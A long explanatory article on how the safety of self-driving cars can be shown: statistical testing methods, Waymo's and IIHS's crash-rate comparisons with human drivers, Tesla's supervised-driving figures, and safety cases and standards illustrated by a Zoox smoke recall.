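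In the example above, exactly one of the two channels misses a real object in about two cases out of 10,000. If the software dismisses the correct detection in 1% of these disagreements, the total miss rate rises from one in a million to three in a million. If it does so half the time, the car misses one object in 10,000, which is no better than with one sensor.

If the software resolves 99% of the conflicts correctly, a camera-only system would need to miss fewer than one-thirtieth as many objects as the example's camera to do as well. More training data could plausibly achieve that for unfamiliar objects in clear weather. It is less likely to help when fog or glare has removed the object from the image, because training can't recover what the camera didn't record.

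The most useful evidence would come from cars that carry all the sensors. A developer could run two versions of the software on the same drives, one using every sensor and one using only cameras, each trained as well as possible. For each version, it would count missed hazards and false detections separately in clear weather, fog, glare and darkness. People would have to check the recordings independently, because the count would otherwise omit hazards that both versions missed.

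If the camera-only version missed no more hazards in fog and glare than the version with a second sensor, the case for that sensor would be weak. If it missed many that the other version detected, the argument for cameras alone would fail unless more camera data closed the gap. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate of at most one in a million takes three million encounters without a miss, but a large difference between the versions in fog would show up after far fewer.

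Comparing Tesla's crash rate with that of a robotaxi company that uses lidar wouldn't settle the question, because the cars also differ in planners, roads and human supervision. The internal test records that NHTSA requested about "Radar Saves Us" might be more relevant, if they include a comparison on the same cars.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. The supplier Continental funded the study and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes that conclusion more credible.

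One approach is to count encounters with a hazard and skip the uneventful miles between them:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter

If a developer wants at most one crash with a stationary vehicle per 100 million miles, and a car encounters a stationary vehicle in its lane every 1,000 miles, the system can fail at most once in 100,000 encounters. Showing this takes 300,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles of ordinary driving. A test track can stage the encounters one after another, but at ten minutes each, a single track running day and night would still need nearly six years.

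The developer also has to know how often the hazard occurs. If it estimates both this frequency and the failure rate per encounter at 97.5% confidence, the combined result holds with at least 95% confidence, and the number of clean encounters required rises to about 370,000.

This method assumes that the staged encounters are as varied as real ones, but encounters with dummy cars on a dry track are less varied. Testers also can't run every combination of speed, distance and light, so they assume that a car that passes two neighbouring cases will pass the ones in between. Li and colleagues found that this kind of assumption often failed for the open autopilots they tested. They also warn against tests that are too easy. For example, a car that drives through a green light without changing speed may have recognised the light or ignored it.

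Ordinary driving can reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in a list of encounters. Zhao and colleagues show that neither staged testing nor road testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 staged tests equally among 100 types of scenario, so that each gets 1,000. If a fault affects a type that makes up 0.1% of real driving, 100,000 randomly chosen road situations would include that type only about 100 times, and staged testing would probably find the fault sooner. If the type makes up 5% of driving, road testing would include it about 5,000 times and would probably find the fault sooner.

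### Near misses and minor failures

A developer can also count events that happen more often than crashes. ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when no component has broken, applies this method to false emergency braking. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in one out of ten false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in time in one of five such cases. One false braking in 50 then leads to a crash, so the developer can allow 50 times as many false brakings as crashes. Showing that false brakings stay within that limit takes a fiftieth of the miles needed to show the same for crashes.

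The calculation assumes that the two fractions also apply to the new system, but they may not. If the new system brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, for example, another vehicle will be close behind more often.

A bolder extrapolation uses near misses to estimate crash rates. Statisticians record how close a car comes to other road users, fit a curve to the closest approaches and estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Betschinske and colleagues cite research in which this method gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than the zero-failure test needs, though the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness.

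The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a car that often brakes slightly late. It is much less convincing for missed detections, because a car that never detects an unusual trailer will hit the first one in its path without braking, with no earlier near misses to reveal the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar objection to counting human interventions, since the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in the rare, difficult cases.

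### Simulated miles

A simulator can produce a billion miles without putting anyone at risk, but those miles are useful evidence only if the failure rate in the simulator is close to the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to test this and illustrate it with invented numbers. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, a new run has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%), and the simulator narrowly passes.

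A tolerance of two percentage points is very large for rare failures. If the car had no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the rates would match, but by the 3/*n* rule the real crash rate could still be as high as one in 167 scenarios. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can pass the comparison with a small road sample because both miss the same problems, and that two similar rates can come from entirely different failures. They want developers to combine the comparison with evidence that the simulator's physics are right.

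An update to the car's software can also invalidate the comparison. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that predicts one driving policy's crash rate almost perfectly. When a new policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator fails to predict the resulting crashes because its simulated drivers don't react as real ones would. A developer that relies on simulated miles would therefore have to repeat at least part of the road comparison after each major change to the planner.

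## Crash rates of deployed fleets

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's public safety data. That is almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires, which is 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have already been involved in fatal crashes, so they can't pass that version of the test. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the mileage is large enough to compare the fleet's injury record with that of human drivers in some detail.

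### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

A crash rate is a number of crashes divided by a number of miles. Waymo counts crashes from the reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and it publishes the miles itself. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official traffic estimates from the same counties. The comparison is then:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate)

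Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate was 3.77, a reduction of 82%.

Most of the difficulty is in calculating the human rate. Waymo counts each of its cars that is in a crash, so the human rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look 1.7 times as dangerous as it should.

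The human and self-driving crash rates also have to come from the same kinds of roads. Waymo's human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven little. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, so a fleet that works mainly downtown is compared with a higher human crash rate.

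People don't report every crash to the police, whereas a robotaxi company has to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The correction relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably slightly understates its advantage in those categories.

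### Results by type of crash

Waymo's most detailed peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the 56.7 million rider-only miles its fleet had driven through January 2025. It divides crashes into 11 types and compares the rate of each with that of human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle crashes. None of the 11 types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

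The fleet has since driven almost five times as far, and the overall picture has hardly changed:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If random variation in the count of three were the only uncertainty, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 85% to 99%.

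The injury crashes also show where the fleet has improved least on human drivers:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
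| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by detecting it and braking, but it can do much less about an inattentive driver behind it. If most of these 88 crashes were other vehicles hitting a Waymo from behind, better perception would not prevent many of them, though smoother braking might.

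These totals cover every software version the fleet has used. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes to compare. The pooled rate describes the latest version only if that version is no worse than the earlier ones.

The choice of outcome affects the result too. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023), found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. According to its release notes, Waymo reorganised its data page around injuries and airbag deployments in June 2025 and moved the less severe outcomes to the downloads. Injuries matter more than minor damage, but readers who don't open the downloads see only the outcomes on which Waymo does best.

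### Driving at night

Human drivers crash far more often late at night. Waymo's standard comparison can't account for this because official traffic figures are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, instead used hourly traffic data from the company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends.

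Waymo's fleet drives about four times as large a share of its miles late at night as human drivers do. Human drivers with the fleet's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (77% to 88%) across 127 million miles, 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with a serious injury or death (78% to 100%). Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that the fleet was in 359 fewer injury crashes than matched human drivers would have been, and that 53% of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

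Matching by time of day makes the comparison fairer, but the human benchmark then includes a larger share of drunk and exhausted drivers. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise have driven. The night-time figures are accurate for a passenger who would have driven home drunk from a bar, but they overstate the benefit for one who would have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

Waymo says that no public data on taxis or human ride-hailing cover enough outcomes for a comparison with its robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) was an early attempt for San Francisco, with only about a million driverless Waymo miles. It compared two robotaxi companies with human ride-hail drivers, counting crashes of any severity. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, but Cruise's was much higher. Since the two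 companies' results differed this much in the same city, a low crash rate for one company's system isn't evidence that robotaxis in general are safe.

A careful, sober human driver would be an even harder standard. Waymo uses one in its simulations, a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so their crash rate can't be calculated. If impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of the human injury crashes and a negligible share of the miles, the remaining drivers would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 64%.

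### Who has checked the figures

Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues, who wrote these studies, are Waymo researchers. Anonymous reviewers for the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* examined their methods, and anyone can download the list of crashes and the miles driven in each area to repeat the calculations. The mileage comes from Waymo alone, but the company would need to have overstated it more than fivefold for its true injury rate to be as high as the human one.

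The most substantial outside check comes from IIHS, an insurer-funded institute that also rates driver-assistance systems. Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners, but insurers pay for crashes and have good reason to want accurate rates. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads or occurred under manual control. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

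That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60% to 75%). For crashes with a known, nonfatal injury, it was 81% lower. Crashes involving cyclists were the only type for which Waymo's estimated rate was higher than the human one, but that estimate was based on three crashes and was very uncertain.

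The result depends on the researchers' judgment about minor incidents. They rejected 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents, and about 16% of the incidents they rejected across all companies had some police involvement on record. If the same share applied to Waymo and all of those crashes belonged in the count, the reduction would fall to about 44%. The reduction would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 crashes. Three people reading carefully are very unlikely to have made that many mistakes in the same direction.

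The two sets of results differ most for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer, and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while the one Teoh and colleagues used is 1.27. Their benchmark averages over the whole urban area, including the suburbs, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's method is better in principle because its cars don't spend their time in the suburbs, but the percentage for a single city evidently depends heavily on the benchmark. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the human rate of 1.27, a deliberately unfavourable choice, still gives a reduction of 47%.

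Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but their sample was small. Waymo's later data, which cover far more miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers.

Insurance claims can be used to check crash rates without relying on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This largely answers an objection in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific*, which calls for a comparison with newer vehicles and found no sign that Waymo had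 made one. However, the study isn't fully independent, because Waymo took part in it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

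This agrees with IIHS, which found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit by other vehicles 40% less often. But Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Jang's study, so the study provides little evidence about Waymo's competitors.

Jang also found a problem with the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had done the striking, but the language model recognised only seven of them from the text, perhaps because the wording makes the companies' cars look passive. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. IIHS's researchers relied on the descriptions, so their figure for striking collisions could be too low for the same reason, although people may read the descriptions more critically than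 a language model does.

### Cars with nobody inside

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger may be empty, while a human-driven car always carries at least one person who can get hurt. In IIHS's sample, 48% of the driverless Waymos were empty when they crashed, and 81% of the crashes of empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, against 66% of human drivers' crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

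Trips without passengers explain much less of the difference in crash rates per mile than of the difference in injury rates. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars have 95% fewer crashes in which their own airbags deploy than human drivers have. That is a good argument that the cars avoid hard impacts and don't merely have fewer people to injure.

Empty miles also matter because they don't take anyone anywhere. If half of Waymo's miles were empty (the company doesn't publish the share), it would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate. For someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, this rate is arguably more relevant than the rate over all miles.

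### Deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US traffic death rate since 2014 at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At an illustrative rate of 1.2, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have a 4% chance of driving that far without a death. Having no deaths over that distance would have been just enough to show, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate was no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles.

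But at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by then. In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in one of the other cars and injuring seven people. Shaban reported that it was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat, and that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off. A Waymo spokesperson said the car was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian (Boing Boing, 2025).

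These crashes belong in the fleet's count even though the Waymo apparently caused neither, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a light. Removing such cases only from the fleet's count would make the fleet look safer than it is.

The benchmark of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers deaths on all roads, while Waymo's comparisons count vehicles involved in crashes on ordinary streets. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, it would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With the benchmark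 of 1.2, the chance would be 37%. One more fatal crash would raise the 6% to 15%.

The record so far is encouraging, but a comparison of deaths is only just becoming possible, as Waymo itself says. The company doesn't report deaths separately yet. It has published local benchmarks in advance, which will make it harder to choose a flattering one later. The choice makes a large difference, because Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

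In a later fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the lane of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the man about 46 metres away and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side. It then stopped and stayed where it was, unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023. Dallas isn't among the five areas covered by the 271.3 million miles, so adding this death to the count would also require adding the miles driven there.

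### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla also publishes safety figures, but for cars that a human driver must supervise. CleanTechnica calls these statistics "by and large useless" because they are too broad, use too generic a comparison and include little detail.

As with the German motorway figures, a broad comparison can make a system look safer just because people use it mostly on safer roads. In Waymo's research, human drivers' fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. If freeways make up 30% of all driving but 70% of driving with the system, a system exactly as safe as human drivers on each type of road will have a fatal crash rate 27% lower than the overall human rate. The comparison also favors the system if its users have newer cars than average or switch it off in fog.

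Better matching would remove much of this bias, but it would not separate the software from the driver. In simplified form:

crash rate with supervision = *u* × (1 − *c*) + *d*

Here *u* is how often the software makes an error that would lead to a crash, *c* is the share of those errors that the driver corrects, and *d* is the rate of crashes that the driver causes, for instance by grabbing the wheel when nothing was wrong. A company that publishes only the total leaves *u* unknown, the same problem that crash investigators face. If *d* is zero, all three of these systems have the same record:

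| Software errors that would cause a crash, per million miles | Share the driver corrects | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

All three would have crash rates about 75% below IIHS's human rate of 4.06. Without a driver, the first would still crash about 75% less often than people do, the second two and a half times as often, and the third about 250 times as often.

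Drivers may also become complacent as the software improves. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A rise or fall in the crash rate therefore doesn't show how close the system is to driving without supervision.

There is still a reasonable case for publishing supervised figures. Tesla sells a system that people are supposed to supervise, and a buyer wants to know whether using it that way makes a crash less likely. A crash rate that includes the effect of the driver's corrections answers that question. A large fleet also encounters far more hazards than any test track could stage.

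To answer the buyer's question properly, Tesla would have to compare crash rates with and without assistance for similar drivers in the same car models, on the same roads and in the same weather. Even this comparison could mislead, because drivers choose when to switch assistance on. Tesla could avoid this problem by releasing an update to a random half of its owners first and comparing the two groups' crash rates over all the miles they drive, with assistance on or off.

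Estimating how the software would perform alone requires a record of every time the driver takes over and a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Waymo made such an estimate before it removed its drivers on a large scale. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators aboard. When an operator intervened, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the intervention, and it counted the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. The Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle in only one collision, which was simulated. The resulting estimate of *u* is only as good as the simulator, but Tesla could produce one the same way from its own logs.

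Waymo's rider-only cars can ask remote staff for extra information in unusual situations. The company runs its passenger service with that help, so the crash rate describes the service as it operates rather than the software alone.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Crash rates from Tesla cars that drive without supervision would be much more informative about the software. By November 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service area in Austin was about 440 square miles, according to EVwire, the site that published Alvarez's report. The size of the area doesn't show how far the cars have driven or how often they crash.

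NHTSA requires Tesla to report its robotaxis' crashes, but no federal rule requires companies to report their miles. As of July 2026, IIHS said that only Waymo provided its driverless mileage, so no one could know how common crashes were for other companies. Even if Tesla published its miles, it would have to separate those with an employee supervising from those without, or the crash rate would have the same problem as the figures for supervised driving.

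Tesla could provide useful evidence fairly soon. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. After about 920,000 driverless miles with no injury crashes, a company could use the 3/*n* rule to show that its rate was below that benchmark. A company with a few crashes would need more miles, but still a tiny fraction of those needed to compare death rates. IIHS wants companies to report mileage by month, location and type of supervision, which would make this calculation possible for every fleet.

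### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates leave out harm that a car causes without hitting anything. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, for example, no crash record will include the death. *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes Waymo cars that blocked traffic and disrupted emergency services, but its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence about any particular incident. To judge how serious the problem is, a city would have to record how often robotaxis delay emergency crews and for how long, and compare that with the delays human drivers cause.

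Traffic violations are missing for the same reason. Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall, but these violations didn't add to the crash rate because the cars didn't hit a child.

Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi brakes for a shadow and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash won't count, even though the robotaxi may have caused it. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, so the exclusion doesn't bias the comparison much unless robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do.

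As a measure of perception, crash rates have one largest omission, which is errors that do no harm. A robotaxi might fail to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement. Crash rates also respond slowly when perception gets worse. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, and it has had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, or about one every ten weeks at that pace. If an update doubled the rate to one every five weeks, it could take many months to distinguish the change from bad luck. Waymo would see the change much sooner in its internal records of missed detections.

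Some crashes deserve individual attention, not just inclusion in a rate. KQED reported that in January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. This is one of about 180 injury crashes in the fleet's statistics. NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations, since a single crash near a school can reveal a fault that would matter at every other school.

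A fleet's crash rate in one city is also weak evidence of its safety in another. In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of matching that record. The reductions in Atlanta's injury and airbag crashes were already statistically significant, which is better evidence that the system had adapted to the city. But none of the five areas in Waymo's data gets much snow, and the comparisons exclude freeways, so they can't show how safely the cars would drive in a snowstorm or on a freeway.

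A rate per mile also leaves out the effect of extra driving. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. For trips that replace a human driver, its own figures suggest it could drive 5.6 miles for every human mile replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip replaces no human driving, and every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

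## Safety cases, standards and independent audits

A fleet has a crash rate only after it has driven for some time, but its developer has to decide beforehand whether the cars can drive without supervision. The developer bases this decision on simulations, track tests, supervised driving and analyses of the design, none of which is conclusive alone. In a safety case, the developer explains why these results together justify the decision.

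A safety case applies only to a stated use, so one for robotaxis in Phoenix doesn't cover the same cars in a Boston winter. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who helped write one of the main standards, is a well-known critic of how companies make their safety cases.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, which should be precise enough that a test could prove it wrong. For example, "The car detects a stopped emergency vehicle at night in time to stop" is much better than "The car handles emergency vehicles safely," which is too vague.

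In the argument of a safety case, the developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and explains why together they are sufficient to support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, driving logs or calculations. The developer also makes assumptions, for example about how often the car will meet an emergency vehicle. If an assumption is wrong, the main claim may be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

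Setting out the parts of a safety case separately lets a reader find the weak step. In the template that Salay and colleagues criticised, the weak step was the lack of a connection between the detector's accuracy and the vehicle's crash rate.

Developers usually begin with a broad claim and divide it by type of hazard. Waymo's slides (Victor, 2021) separate architecture, behaviour and operations. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, similarly separates the vehicle, its driving software and fleet operations.

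### What each standard adds

Five documents cover most of what a safety case for an automated car should contain. They address different ways a car could hit a parked fire engine at night.

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera fails and its image freezes |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without a fault | The camera works, but flare from the flashing lights lowers the confidence score |
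| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components | The training images include too few fire engines at night |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case itself | The developer never considered smoke, and no independent reviewer noticed |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | The design and testing of a whole automated driving system | The car detects the fire engine but has no safe response to a blocked road |

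Under ISO 26262, engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the requirements are. The driver-control part of the rating is of little help for a robotaxi, which has no driver. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a reprint of Zoox's own account, describes how the company then deliberately introduces faults in simulation and on real hardware to check that the car reaches a safe state.

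ISO 26262 does little to address cases where every component works as designed but the detector still misses a truck. ISO 21448 covers these cases. Engineers using it look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous response. They try to reduce both known dangerous scenarios and undiscovered ones, though work on the undiscovered ones has no clear end.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this kind of reasoning to machine learning, including the choice of training data. It is a publicly available specification, and ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification. ISO can publish both types of document before a field is ready for a full standard.

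UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case must address and sets rules for its reviewers. None of the five documents sets a maximum miss rate for parked fire engines. A company can follow all five and still choose too lenient a target or overlook a hazard.

The companies also help write the standards. Victor's slides list Waymo staff as co-authors of parts of what became ISO/TS 5083. This is hard to avoid because much of the expertise is in the industry, but it is a reason not to treat conformity with a standard as an independent assessment.

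### One claim worked through

Consider the claim about the emergency vehicle for a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. The numbers that follow are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from any company. Suppose the car takes one second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s²:

required distance = 27.8 × 1 + 27.8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 92 metres

Suppose that a car meets a stopped emergency vehicle in its path at night once every 10,000 miles, that every missed detection leads to a crash, and that the developer will tolerate one such crash per 100 million miles. In 100 million miles the car has 10,000 of these encounters, so it can miss at most one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to show this at 95% confidence.

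The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| Braking at 3 m/s² on a wet road | The car must detect the vehicle at 156 metres |
| Two seconds to respond | The car must detect the vehicle at 120 metres |
| One encounter every 1,000 miles | Misses must stay below 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 encounters to show |
| Only one miss in ten leads to a crash | Misses must stay below 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 encounters to show |

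Late detection doesn't help much at this speed. A car that detected the fire engine at 60 metres would still hit it at about 71 km/h. The last row is still tempting for a developer, because it requires only a tenth of the testing.

The argument then needs several smaller claims. The sensors must pick out a fire engine at 92 metres in the dark, and the detector must score it above the threshold while its lights are flashing. The tracker must confirm the object quickly, because waiting for five frames at ten frames a second uses half of the one-second delay. The brakes must achieve 6 m/s² on the roads in the operating domain. Each claim needs different evidence, from night-time range measurements to ordinary brake tests.

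Even then, the claim covers only detection. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg early enough to stop but still hit her. The safety case needs another claim, that the car will stop in time, and must allot some of the tolerable crashes to failures to stop.

The tolerable crash rate for each hazard also has to be low enough that the total across all hazards is acceptable. If a developer allowed one crash per 100 million miles for each of 100 different hazards, it would allow one crash per million miles in total.

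### Where the 30,000 encounters would come from

Ordinary driving would supply 30,000 encounters only after 300 million miles, so a developer would have to stage or simulate most of them. The main difficulty would then be making the encounters independent of one another, because driving past the same fire engine 30,000 times mostly shows that the car can detect that fire engine.

Koopman raised the same objection to field testing in a 2019 post on edge cases. If the detector never recognises one unusual type of rescue vehicle that makes up one in 5,000 real encounters, its overall miss rate is at least two in 10,000, twice the limit. The car can still pass all 30,000 staged tests if they don't include that type of vehicle.

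Koopman (2019) gives an example of a test that is too simple, in which an average-sized man in neutral summer clothes crosses the road. The equivalent here would be a clean red fire engine parked squarely in the lane on a dry night.

A 2026 incident shows how a safety claim can leave out the condition that matters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid an active fire scene that no one had cordoned off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt.

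Zoox told NHTSA about the event five days later, and Zoox's safety committee decided on 7 July to file a recall. The recall covered all 105 vehicles running the software, which in certain situations might "not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox released an update on 15 July and said it had found no other event of this kind.

A detector that recognised every visible fire engine could have failed in the same way. To cover this case, the claim would have to state that in smoke the car either still detects the vehicle or detects that its view is blocked and stops. Events this rare won't appear often in driving logs, so a developer has to anticipate them through hazard analysis. Zoox's analysis evidently did not lead to software that could handle this scene.

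A single incident doesn't necessarily refute a safety case. When a claim allows one incident in 100 million miles, Koopman recommends checking the fleet's history to see whether an incident could be the one the developer allowed for or is part of a trend. A fleet that met this target would still have a 39% chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million miles. The chance in its first 5 million miles would be only 5%, so an incident that early would be a good reason to suspect the claim.

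### How companies produce the evidence

Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies. Most described testing software first in simulation, then with real computers, then in a real vehicle, on a proving ground and finally on public roads. Simulation is cheap and suits rare or dangerous situations. The later stages reveal delays, hardware failures and sensor effects that a simulator leaves out. Engineers return to earlier stages when the software or the scenarios change.

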